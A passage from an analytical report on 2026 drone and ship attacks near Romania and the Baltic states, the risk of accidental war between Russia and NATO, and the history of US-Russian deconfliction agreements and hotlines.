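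In a podcast interview in November, Miruță said that after he had sent the aircraft, Russia notified Romania of a ban on flights in the area. Digi24's *A fost o criză uriașă* reports that the notice arrived while the F-16s were in the air, but Antena 3 reports that it arrived shortly after he gave the order. Miruță thought that Russia might attack aircraft that ignored the ban, whether or not it had the right to. He let the mission continue, and Russia did not react.

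This account comes from one politician, who gave it three months later and also called the decision an act of courage. The notice may have been unrelated to the F-16s, since Russia often closes areas for its war.

If Miruță's account is right, the pilots took off before Russia had set the limit they were about to cross. A Russian attack on them at that point would have been inadvertent escalation. Once the ministry had the notice, continuing was a deliberate risk taken to protect the people on the platform. Romania might also have faced the consequences without a clear NATO guarantee. Its chief of staff, General Gheorghiță Vlad, had said in January that Article 5 did not cover infrastructure in the economic zone.

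### Attacks on ships in October and November

In late July Russian attacks led Ukraine to suspend operations at its Black Sea ports and send grain through its Danube ports instead, then through Romania's Sulina Canal and down the Romanian coast. Ships on that route then came under attack. The security firm Diaplous counted three attacks in the wider area in July and August, and at least 15 between 5 October and 17 November, according to Alpha TV's *Οι επιθέσεις στη Μαύρη Θάλασσα δοκιμάζουν τα όρια του ΝΑΤΟ* (2026).

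The deadliest day near Romania was 15 October, when drones hit four merchant ships in Romanian territorial waters and the economic zone. Romania's foreign minister said eight people died. Three drones set the tanker Wine Trader on fire, killing six sailors from Benin and one from Russia, according to Gândul's summary of a CNN report. On 28 October three drone boats sank the Contship Jet, a Greek-owned container ship, about 25 kilometres off Bulgaria. Rescuers saved all 18 crew members. A French surveillance aircraft filmed one of the drone boats heading for the ship, and Ambrey thought the boat resembled a Russian type.

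These were almost certainly deliberate attacks. In each case, several drones hit a single ship, and some of the drones in this campaign can hit moving targets, which a basic Shahed cannot do. Hitting a moving ship requires either an operator who can see it or software that recognises it, and it is not publicly known which Russia used.

Russia denies targeting Ukraine's neighbours, but its defence ministry has repeatedly claimed that ships it attacked were carrying military or dual-use goods for Ukraine. Andriy Ryzhenko, a former Ukrainian naval officer, told Reuters that Russia mainly wants to cut grain exports and that testing NATO is a secondary aim. If he is right, Russia accepted a greater risk of a fight with NATO without seeking one.

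Ukraine also attacks merchant ships. Ambrey attributed 137 attacks to Ukraine and 92 to Russia in the third quarter of 2026, though in October it counted 38 Russian attacks and 5 Ukrainian ones. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American companies had complained about Ukraine hitting ships that carried their oil. Attacks by either side could therefore harm American interests.

The campaign continued on 13 and 14 November, when drones damaged four ships off Sulina. Outlook India's *NATO’s Black Sea Dilemma* (2026) describes the growing concern in NATO about attacks so close to its members. Early on 17 November, explosions woke the crew of the Gas Husky, a tanker carrying 3,400 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas from Egypt to Romania. A second drone hit five minutes later, and the 19 crew members escaped on a raft. Digi24's *Războiul hibrid al lui Putin a devenit cinetic* reports that they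 later told Politico that four drones, apparently all uncrewed boats, had hit the ship.

### From late November to early December

On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles landed in south-eastern Poland, and the Polish government accused Russia of an "intentional provocation". The next day a Ukrainian drone hit the Sparta II, a cargo ship with links to the Russian military, in the Gulf of Finland. CBS News reports that a burning cargo ship then drifted into Finnish waters. On 22 November Ukraine attacked two Russian ships, including a warship, in the Libyan port of Benghazi and killed two Libyan naval officers. The forces that control eastern Libya promised to retaliate against Ukraine.

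NATO has responded mostly with surveillance. *Forţele Navale Române, măsuri pentru creşterea siguranţei navigaţiei* (Realitatea de Tulcea, 2026) reports that a French patrol aircraft has joined Romania's navy in watching the Black Sea. *Amenințarea Rusiei în Marea Neagră* (Dima, 2026) reports an interview in which Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, asked NATO to monitor Neptun Deep. But the alliance has not started an operation to protect merchant ships, according to Observator News' *Războiul lui Putin se apropie de țărmul NATO*. One reason is that Turkey, which controls the straits, has long preferred to leave the sea's security to the states that border it.

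On 30 November a crewed US surveillance jet, the ARTEMIS II, left its usual routes and flew along Romania's borders with Ukraine and Moldova, Vedomosti reported, citing TASS. Two days later, at a meeting of NATO foreign ministers, Rubio warned that the war might "metastasise" into other countries. Neculăescu asked the allies for anti-drone weapons. When Reuters asked whether NATO's measures had changed Russia's calculations, he said it was "too early" to tell, according to Antena 3's *România a cerut aliaților NATO mai multe capacități de combatere a dronelor* (2026).

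On the morning of 6 December, Romanian radar detected a possible aircraft about 30 kilometres from Sulina. Two F-16s took off, and the authorities warned people in the area at 06:59. The radar signal then disappeared, and the alert ended at 07:54, according to LB.ua's *Румунія підіймала винищувачі через невідому ціль поблизу узбережжя Чорного моря* (2026). The signal may have come from a drone that crashed or turned away, or there may have been nothing there.

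### Drones that probably strayed

The clearest malfunctions involved Ukrainian drones in the Baltic region. In March 2026 Ukraine began frequent attacks on Russian oil ports near Estonia and Finland, and Russia jammed the drones' navigation. One drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Others crashed in Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, where one had an unexploded warhead. Ukraine apologised to Finland the next day. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia, damaging four empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister resigned after criticism of the country's air defences.

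On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Ukraine apologised again. The incident was easy to contain because Estonia supports Ukraine and neither government wanted a dispute.

Russia's reaction was more dangerous. Russian officials suggested that the Baltic states were letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, which the Baltic governments denied. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would respond if the accusation were true. In late May, eight Nordic and Baltic states condemned Russian threats to use force against Latvia and other countries in the region. A Ukrainian drone that flies off course, perhaps because of Russian jamming, can therefore bring Russia closer to a conflict with a NATO member, even though neither of them launched it.

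American forces in the region have had at least one unexplained drone encounter. In October 2025, two unidentified drones flew over a US Army camp in southern Estonia, and one was brought down with an anti-drone gun.

On 4 June 2026 Ukraine lost control of four drone boats and suspected Russian electronic warfare, according to *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Popescu, 2026). By the next morning one of them was in the Romanian port of Constanța. It had passed through a gap only 60 feet (18 metres) wide and caught in a floating barrier meant to contain oil spills, according to *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Drift is a better explanation for this route than deliberate steering, because Ukraine had warned Romania beforehand that it had lost control of the boat.

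Romanian authorities learned of the boat at about 06:00 and evacuated the area. It exploded at about 10:30 without hurting anyone, according to Info.sk's *Dron v rumunskom prístave patril Ukrajine* (2026). Later that day, the Ukrainian navy publicly acknowledged that the boat was its own. The Russian embassy had said in the preceding hours that it was Ukrainian, Marica notes in *Constanța Port drone explosion*.

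Two further reports are much less certain. One is the claim, mentioned earlier, that a NATO RQ-4D surveillance drone sent five lost-link signals in 2026. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) attributes it to an unnamed air traffic source quoted by TASS, so the article does not independently confirm it. Even if the claim is true, five signals are weak evidence about reliability unless the number of flights is known.

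The other report concerns the AEGIR-W, an armed drone boat made by the American company Sierra Nevada. Robotics.press' *Conflict Assessment* (2026) reported in March that someone had recovered one near Turkey with its warhead intact, apparently after its engine failed. The newsletter relies on Ukrainian amateur analysts and second-hand accounts of Turkish documents. The report remains unconfirmed, and neither Turkey's defence ministry nor the manufacturer had commented when it was published. If it is true, an American-made weapon has gone adrift in the area, and another could reach a Russian ship or port.

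### How quickly governments can identify a drone

The table compares the main cases. None of them is publicly known to involve a weapon that chose its own target.

| Case | Intent | Control | Time to identify the owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Disputed | Probably preset routes | Hours | Allied forces shot down up to four; Article 4 consultations |
| Drones in Finland, March 2026 | Accident | Preset routes, probably disrupted by jamming | About a day | Ukraine apologised |
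| Flats in Galați, May 2026 | Probably a stray from an attack on Ukraine | Probably preset coordinates | Same day | Romania closed a Russian consulate |
| Boat in Constanța, June 2026 | Accident | Remote control, lost after jamming | Same day | Evacuation |
| Boat at Neptun Deep, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; adrift when found | Romania blamed Russia the same day; owner unconfirmed | F-16 fired on it |
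| Contship Jet, October 2026 | Deliberate | Unknown | Bulgaria had not named a culprit by early December | Rescue; search for evidence |
| Gas Husky, November 2026 | Deliberate | Unknown | Still under investigation in early December | Rescue; investigation |
| Radar contact near Sulina, December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not identified | Two F-16s and a public alert |

Governments quickly identified who owned a drone when they had wreckage on land or when the owner came forward. Ukraine had a strong reason to admit its mistakes, because it depends on help from the countries where its drones crashed. Attacks at sea are harder to investigate because the drone blows up, the ship may sink with the evidence, and the attacker gains from staying silent.

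Investigators can identify a drone's owner without learning what the owner intended. Cyrillic markings on the Galați drone showed Romanian investigators that it was Russian, but not whether someone had aimed it at Romania. More likely, it had missed a Ukrainian port just across the border. President Putin suggested that the drone was Ukrainian, which the wreckage contradicted, but a week later the Russian embassy was right about the boat in Constanța. Officials therefore have to check Russian statements rather than assume they are true or false.

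The response to the Neptun Deep boat shows how quickly politicians can make claims that the evidence does not yet support. Miruță announced at 12:51 that the boat had been loaded with explosives, and deleted the sentence 22 minutes later, according to Gândul's *Miruță modifică anunțul despre drona de la Neptun Deep*. He then said there were two boats, and later that there was one and that it did carry explosives. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, blamed Russia that day, before Moscow had commented, ČT24 reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described an escalating campaign of threats.

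Social media users claimed that ten out of ten AI systems had identified the boat as a Ukrainian Magura. Miruță insisted that it was not Ukrainian, citing Ukraine's denial. Ukraine's honesty about the boat in Constanța makes that denial more believable but does not prove it. Miruță said the boat seemed to be drifting with the current rather than being guided by its engine. Russia might have released it on purpose or lost control of it, as Ukraine had lost control of its own boats in June.

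Romania and Bulgaria draw different conclusions from similar attacks. Romania accuses Russia of "systematic" strikes on civilian ships but wants forensic evidence before attributing a particular strike. Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, asks for conclusive proof and argues that accusing Russia has not protected Romania. NATO members might have to agree on who was responsible for a more serious incident before deciding how to respond.

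### Why attacks make accidents harder to recognise

As deliberate attacks become more common, an accident is easier to mistake for an attack, even if accidents are as frequent as before. In an invented example, 20 armed drones come close to ships or platforms in a quiet year, and 18 of them are strays. An officer who assumes that each drone is a stray will be right 90% of the time. In a violent year with 18 strays and 182 attacks, the same assumption will be right only 9% of the time.

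The same evidence leaves the officer less certain in the violent year than in the quiet year. Suppose the officer sees that the drone is drifting without power, which is ten times as likely for a stray as for an attacking drone. In the quiet year, this raises the chance that the drone is a stray from 90% to about 99%. In the violent year, it raises the chance from 9% to only about 50%. At those odds, firing is a reasonable choice when 500 people are on the platform.

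An attacker can also disguise an attack as a malfunction. On 8 September 2026 a jet-powered Russian drone reached Chișinău, Moldova's capital, just as a plane carrying Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was taking off. The drone then flew about 120 kilometres into Romania, turned around and crashed in a Moldovan field. Its timing suggests an assassination attempt, but it could also have been lost, given its wandering course. Both could be true if the drone was sent to attack and then malfunctioned. If it had hit the plane, governments would have had to decide how to respond before they knew whether the strike was deliberate.

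Jamming adds a further complication because it is deliberate but may have unintended effects. The Russian unit that jams a Ukrainian drone usually wants to protect a port and may not care where the drone goes next. Vaidotas Malinionis, a Lithuanian military expert, suspects that Russia also sends some drones into the Baltic states on purpose and then uses the incidents to pressure those states. Investigators could not distinguish between these explanations from wreckage alone. They would need to know the jamming unit's orders.

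### How repeated incidents add up

Small risks add up over many incidents, as they do over many encounters between machines. Suppose each incident independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a clash, meaning an exchange of fire between Russian forces and those of a NATO member. The chance that 500 incidents all pass without a clash is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one clash is about 39%.

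| Chance of a clash per incident | Total chance over 50 incidents | Total chance over 500 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |

The chance that a drone incident leads to a clash is unknown, and the absence of a clash so far rules out only fairly high rates. If the chance were 0.6% per incident, 500 incidents would still pass without a clash about 5% of the time. A clash between Russia and a NATO member such as Romania would not automatically bring in American forces.

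Real incidents are not independent either, because one burst of jamming can send four boats adrift and one political decision can lead to a dozen attacks. If the 500 incidents came in 100 groups of five, and the incidents in each group either all led to a clash or all passed peacefully, the chance of at least one clash would fall from 39% to about 10%. But a tense month could make every incident in it more dangerous, especially if commanders had already lost people.

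Incidents also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The chance of a clash with Russia is close to zero when Romanian divers destroy a drifting mine, but much higher when armed F-16s fly into an area that Russia has just declared closed. Suppose that 480 of the 500 incidents carry no risk and the other 20 carry a 1% risk each. The total chance of a clash would then be about 18%. Keeping Russian and NATO aircraft apart in those 20 cases would reduce that chance, but halving the number of drifting mines would not.

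## Why Washington and Moscow cooperate against accidental war

Keeping Russian and NATO aircraft apart takes some cooperation from Russia, even while NATO members arm Ukraine against it. Enemies have often cooperated in this way because a war that neither government chose would be a disaster for both. CNAS bases its case for confidence-building measures on this shared interest. These measures are steps meant to prevent unintended conflict, such as notification, consultation or rules of conduct. Each side can accept a measure without trusting the other's motives, as long as it thinks the reduction in its own danger outweighs the drawbacks.

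### When a safety measure is worth its cost

Let *C* be what a state would lose in a war, *d* the amount by which a measure lowers the annual probability of war, and *k* what the state loses by adopting the measure. The state gains from the measure when *dC* is greater than *k*.

In a hypothetical example, a war would do each side 1,000,000 units of harm, and rules on how closely pilots may approach each other would lower the annual chance of an accidental war from 0.3% to 0.2%. The rules would then spare each side an expected 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, units of harm a year. If they also did each side 500 units of harm a year through poorer intelligence and restricted flying, both would still be 500 units a year better off. Limits on weapons are harder to agree on because they can leave one side weaker than the other, and because each side needs inspections to know that its rival is not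 cheating.

The result changes for a state that benefits from its rival's fear. Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a minor dispute, but it can create a situation that might get out of hand, and its rival may give way to end the danger. A measure that makes accidents less likely weakens this pressure. If the lost leverage is worth *L*, the state gains from the measure only when *dC* is greater than *k* + *L*.

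| Measure | Benefit (*dC*) | Cost (*k*) | Leverage lost (*L*) | Net gain without leverage | Net gain for a state that uses leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | 500 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 400 |
| Rules on close approaches | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 500 | −300 |
| Same rules when they prevent twice as much risk | 2,000 | 500 | 800 | 1,500 | 700 |

Even a state that profits from fear should want an emergency line, because the line is cheap and does little to reduce that fear in ordinary times. The same state will resist rules for everyday conduct until the danger becomes serious, and may resist them even then, because a more frightened rival is also easier to pressure. If the leverage in the last row doubled to 1,600 along with the risk, the state would lose 100 by accepting the rules.

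Safety measures can also encourage recklessness. If a telephone line makes each incident 20% less likely to lead to war, but commanders who rely on it allow 25% more incidents, the total risk stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Real governments do not know these probabilities, and the drawbacks of a measure are often political. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted American military cooperation with Russia because it did not want to reward the annexation. Later versions of the law exempted talks meant to reduce the risk of conflict, so Congress distinguished between cooperating with Russia and avoiding a war with it.

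### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to send, decode and translate. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flying towards the North Pole strayed off course into Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and American fighters to protect it. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, using Moscow radio partly because a broadcast was faster than a letter. In the same message he complained that Soviet officers could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

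In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which many people still call the red telephone. It carried only text, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate.

During the Six-Day War of June 1967, the hotline made accidents easier to explain, but it did not stop Washington or Moscow from taking risks on purpose. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian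 coast.

The two governments signed a broader agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. Each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must give notice of missile tests that go beyond its territory towards the other side.

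Much of the agreement depends on each government's judgement of what could create a risk of war. It was in force during NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, but it did not prevent the quarrel between Washington and Moscow that followed. There is little public evidence of how often either government has sent the notices about accidents.

In October 1969 President Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that a worried Soviet leadership would press North Vietnam to make concessions, but it didn't work. In 1971 he agreed to measures against accidental war. A government can therefore use the fear of nuclear war as leverage and work to prevent an accidental one within a few years, or even at the same time.

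### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The talks led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed during a summit in Moscow in May 1972.

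The agreement bans specific kinds of dangerous behaviour outside territorial waters:

- Ships that are watching the other side must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or dazzle the people on a ship's bridge with searchlights.
- Pilots must take particular care near ships that are launching or landing aircraft, and may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
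- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets no minimum distance between the two navies, because the negotiators could not agree on one, and it does not limit where either navy may sail. Each navy therefore gave up only some ways of harassing the other and kept its full access to the sea.

The agreement also requires an annual meeting to discuss how it is working. Naval officers ran these meetings with little publicity. They brought film and ships' logs, reviewed the past year's incidents, and could criticise each other frankly without either government losing face. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the Soviet shootdown of a South Korean airliner in 1983, when most other military contact had stopped.

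The US Navy counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 between June 1982 and June 1983, a drop of about 60%. The Soviet navy grew over that period, so there were probably more opportunities for incidents. If encounters had doubled, for example, the rate of serious incidents per encounter would have fallen by about 80%.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from only one side, and the Navy decided what counted as serious. Relations had also improved by 1972, and Soviet captains were gaining experience in the open ocean, so incidents might have fallen without an agreement. The continued low number in 1982–83 is stronger evidence that the agreement helped, because relations were then about as bad as in the 1960s.

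The agreement was much less useful when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988 two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage. The Soviet Union denied that this right applied there, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The captains had followed orders, so better seamanship would not have helped. In September 1989 the two governments settled the legal dispute behind the incident by publishing a common interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. Russia's harassment of the American Reaper drone off Crimea in March 2023 was similar, since Russia was enforcing a closed zone that the United States did not recognise. No comparable settlement exists for those waters today.

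### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In June 1989 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Soviet counterpart signed an agreement that extended similar rules to forces on land and in the air. It covers four peacetime dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, interfering with the other side's operations in areas both have marked for special caution, and harmfully interfering with command networks. The agreement lists radio frequencies and phrases that units can use to contact each other. If one side's forces enter the other's territory by accident, the two sides must resolve the matter without threatening or using force.

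Two of the agreement's four subjects, accidental border crossings and electronic interference, closely match the problems that drones cause in 2026. But the agreement covers only encounters between American and Russian forces, so it does not apply when Russian jamming sends a Ukrainian drone into Latvia. It took effect in January 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over, so it was never tested through a long period of hostility as the 1972 agreement was.

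### The lines for Syria and Ukraine

Russia began bombing Syria on 30 September 2015, where American aircraft were already fighting the Islamic State. Less than three weeks later, the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety, whose text they kept secret. It set up a direct line between their headquarters in the region, which officers often used several times a day. In April 2017, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base, Russia announced that it was suspending the memorandum. It made the same announcement in June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet. The calls continued both times, apparently because Russia wanted to protest in public without losing a line that kept its pilots safe.

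The most severe test came on the night of 7 February 2018, when several hundred pro-government fighters in Syria, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post near Deir ez-Zor where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts before, during and after the battle. The Russian officers said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many attackers, including an unknown number of Russians, and no Americans died.

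The Syria line let the United States defend its troops without mistaking the attack for a decision by the Russian military to fight. But Russia's denial removed any protection the line might have given the mercenaries. A state that uses forces it can disown risks losing them, and the same could be true of unmarked drones.

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon opened another phone line, between American headquarters in Stuttgart and the Russian defence ministry. Staff called two or three times a day to test it, but an American official told Reuters in late November that the United States had used it only once for a real concern, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Unlike in Syria, the two militaries were not flying in the same airspace over Ukraine, so this limited use doesn't show that the line failed.

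Moscow used other contacts when it wanted to prevent a misunderstanding. In November 2024 Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin said it had warned the United States about 30 minutes earlier through the nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two governments created under a 1987 agreement. An unannounced launch of a long-range missile could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack. A few days later General Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, reportedly telephoned his American counterpart to warn him of missile tests in the eastern Mediterranean, where American ships were operating.

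| Measure | Relations when it began | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Improving, eight months after the Cuban crisis | Several crises, including the wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Improving | Little public evidence |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Improving | Regular reviews and complaints, including in hostile years |
| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | Good | Little public evidence |
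| Syria line, 2015 | Hostile | Routine, often daily |
| Ukraine line, 2022 | Extremely hostile | One call about a real concern by late November 2022, and daily tests |

The two emergency lines set up in hostile periods were limited in scope and cheap, while the formal rules of conduct all date from times when relations were good or improving. This pattern fits the calculation above, although six cases are too few to prove it. It also suggests that Washington and Moscow are more likely to keep or add emergency lines in 2026 than to negotiate new rules.

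### After the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (AP, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a treaty that also included China, but China refused.

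Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, argued that an extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty ignored China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*). Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that he could hardly imagine an informal extension (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

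When New START expired in February, the main immediate loss was its legal limits, because inspections and data exchanges had already stopped. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and ended the required data exchanges, although both governments said they were still observing the limits. Over time, each side will be less sure of the other's forces, which makes worst-case planning more likely. The 1971 and 1972 agreements do not depend on New START, so they did not end with it.

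Little has replaced the treaty. Six months after it expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without any arms control. Russian officials have been inconsistent about whether they want talks. In late September Peskov said negotiations should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Three weeks later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no conditions for resuming arms control dialogue, according to RIA Novosti. In June he had said the United States would first have to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков: Россия фиксирует сигналы от США по вопросу стратегической стабильности* (2026)). Moscow appears to want talks but to expect something in return.

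On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first made in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. The signatories gave up very little, and the declaration alone does almost nothing to prevent an accident.

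### Whether the restored military dialogue works

On the day New START expired, the American military announced that it would resume high-level dialogue with the Russian military, with the stated aim of avoiding miscalculation and escalation by either side. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American and NATO forces in Europe, had just met senior Russian officers in Abu Dhabi. An AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue* (2026), gave the loss of an American Reaper drone in March 2023 as an example of the collisions such contact might prevent.

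The earlier break in military contact was less complete than the announcement implied. CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* dates the suspension to the autumn of 2021, but defence ministers and chiefs of staff spoke several times afterwards, including the day after the Reaper was lost. An emergency deconfliction line also stayed open throughout, according to The Telegraph India's *US and Russia agree to resume high-level military dialogue*. The February agreement was supposed to add regular contact to these occasional calls.

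In late August, Politico found it unclear whether anyone had used the restored link since February, according to Digi24's *NATO şi Moscova riscă un război accidental în lipsa dialogului*. Colonel O'Donnell, the NATO military spokesman, would not say whether Grynkewich and Gerasimov had ever spoken, only that Grynkewich was still willing to talk. O'Donnell would probably have described their relationship differently if the two generals had been in regular contact. But secrecy alone is little evidence that they were not, since the Syria line worked well under a secret agreement.

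Talks about Ukraine have given American and Russian officials another chance to meet. On 10 November Russian, Ukrainian and American officials began their first round of talks since February, again in Abu Dhabi. Vedomosti reported that Grynkewich expected more progress on military questions there. Late that month Ryabkov told TASS that the next round had no date, but that separate Russian-American talks on bilateral disputes would definitely take place, perhaps before the end of the year. Contact that depends on peace talks may end when the talks stall, and an accident might be hardest to explain then.

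Russia says a separate channel with NATO works. A Russian diplomat told TASS in January that one emergency channel had survived when NATO broke off contact in 2022. According to RIA Novosti, Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister, said in February that confidential military contacts had taken place "as needed" at a fairly high level, and repeated on 23 October that the channel exists and that Russia uses it when necessary. O'Donnell also said in August that NATO and Russia had several channels that they considered open. Because officials on both sides agree, the channel very probably exists. But neither Grushko nor O'Donnell named an incident in which it helped, so there is no public evidence of how quickly a Russian officer would answer or what that officer could decide.

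### The CIA director's visit to Moscow

On 25 August John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, visited Moscow unannounced. Digi24 reported, citing unnamed sources, that he warned Russian officials not to escalate the conflict with America's NATO allies, especially the Baltic states. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the trip mostly routine and said it helped build intelligence channels that could be useful in a crisis, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Bloomberg. These accounts are compatible, since Ratcliffe could have delivered a serious warning on a trip also meant to maintain contact.

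In a radio interview, Rubio said that the United States has to be able to communicate with Russia because of the size of its nuclear arsenal, according to El Balad. In July he said that the two countries had kept talking at the most tense moments of the Cold War and that this had helped them avoid catastrophe (RIA Novosti), a claim supported by the hotline messages of 1967.

Private warnings are most useful against inadvertent escalation, because a government learns from them which actions its rival won't tolerate. They do less to stop a government that already knows this and intends to act anyway. William Burns, then the CIA director, flew to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Russia against invading Ukraine, and Russia invaded three months later.

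### Britain's unanswered calls

Russia has been less willing to talk to Britain. The two countries' chiefs of staff last spoke in September 2022, shortly after a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea, according to a Times report summarised in Adevărul's *Șeful Statului Major General al armatei ruse nu răspunde la telefon*. When the British chief, Admiral Tony Radakin, later asked for more calls, the Russians replied politely that his counterpart, Gerasimov, was too busy. Radakin's successor, Sir Richard Knighton, also tried and got no answer.

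In November 2026 Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told the Financial Times that he wanted military channels to Russia as well as the British embassy in Moscow, because "there is always a risk of miscalculation" (The Jerusalem Post's *UK calls for increased military communication with Russia*). The newspaper also reported that Russia had so far rejected British attempts to restore informal contacts with senior defence officials. One British official said miscalculation seemed a greater risk than deliberate escalation, according to Anews.

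Britain and Russia have some rules for encounters at sea under Britain's own 1986 incidents agreement with the Soviet Union. But the rules are less useful if no senior official will discuss a violation. John Foreman, a former British military attaché in Moscow, told The Times of several recent incidents, including warning shots at a yacht and artillery exercises in the English Channel. Britain is a nuclear power and a NATO member, so a clash over one of these incidents could also involve the United States.

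### Two readings of Russian conduct

One reading is that Russia wants to avoid a war with the United States and takes reasonable care to do so. It warned Washington before firing the Oreshnik, kept the Syria line open while publicly claiming to have suspended it, and did not respond with force when Romania shot down its drones. Nikolai Korchunov, the Russian ambassador to Norway, told Politico in August that the lack of dialogue was significantly increasing the risk of a military confrontation, and called for direct contact between Grynkewich and Gerasimov. Russia also has some grounds for blaming NATO for the lack of dialogue, because NATO suspended political dialogue after the 2022 invasion.

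According to the other reading, Russia deliberately creates danger to find out how much risk NATO will accept. Some European officials say Russian intrusions into allied airspace are tests of NATO's response, AP reported in the Los Angeles Times. Poland's prime minister said Russia had probably timed the 20 November missile landings to coincide with European exercises in Poland for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026).

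Russia has sometimes gained by creating danger. The United States moved its drone routes farther from Crimea after the March 2023 collision, and it may have withdrawn its drones from the Black Sea after Russia's June 2024 threat. Korchunov's warning about accidental war could also serve as pressure, since it encourages frightened governments to offer Moscow better terms.

A government can fear war and still take these risks. Suppose Russia gains 300 units from each intrusion and, as before, would lose 1,000,000 in a war. An intrusion benefits Russia on average as long as the chance that it causes a war is below 300 in 1,000,000, or 0.03%. At 0.02%, the expected loss is only 200. But 100 such intrusions would together have about a 2% chance of causing a war, and NATO members would suffer much of the harm without receiving any of the gain. Russia's leaders could also easily underestimate the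 chance of war, because a pilot might misunderstand an order, as one apparently did in 2022, or a drone might fly somewhere its operators did not intend.

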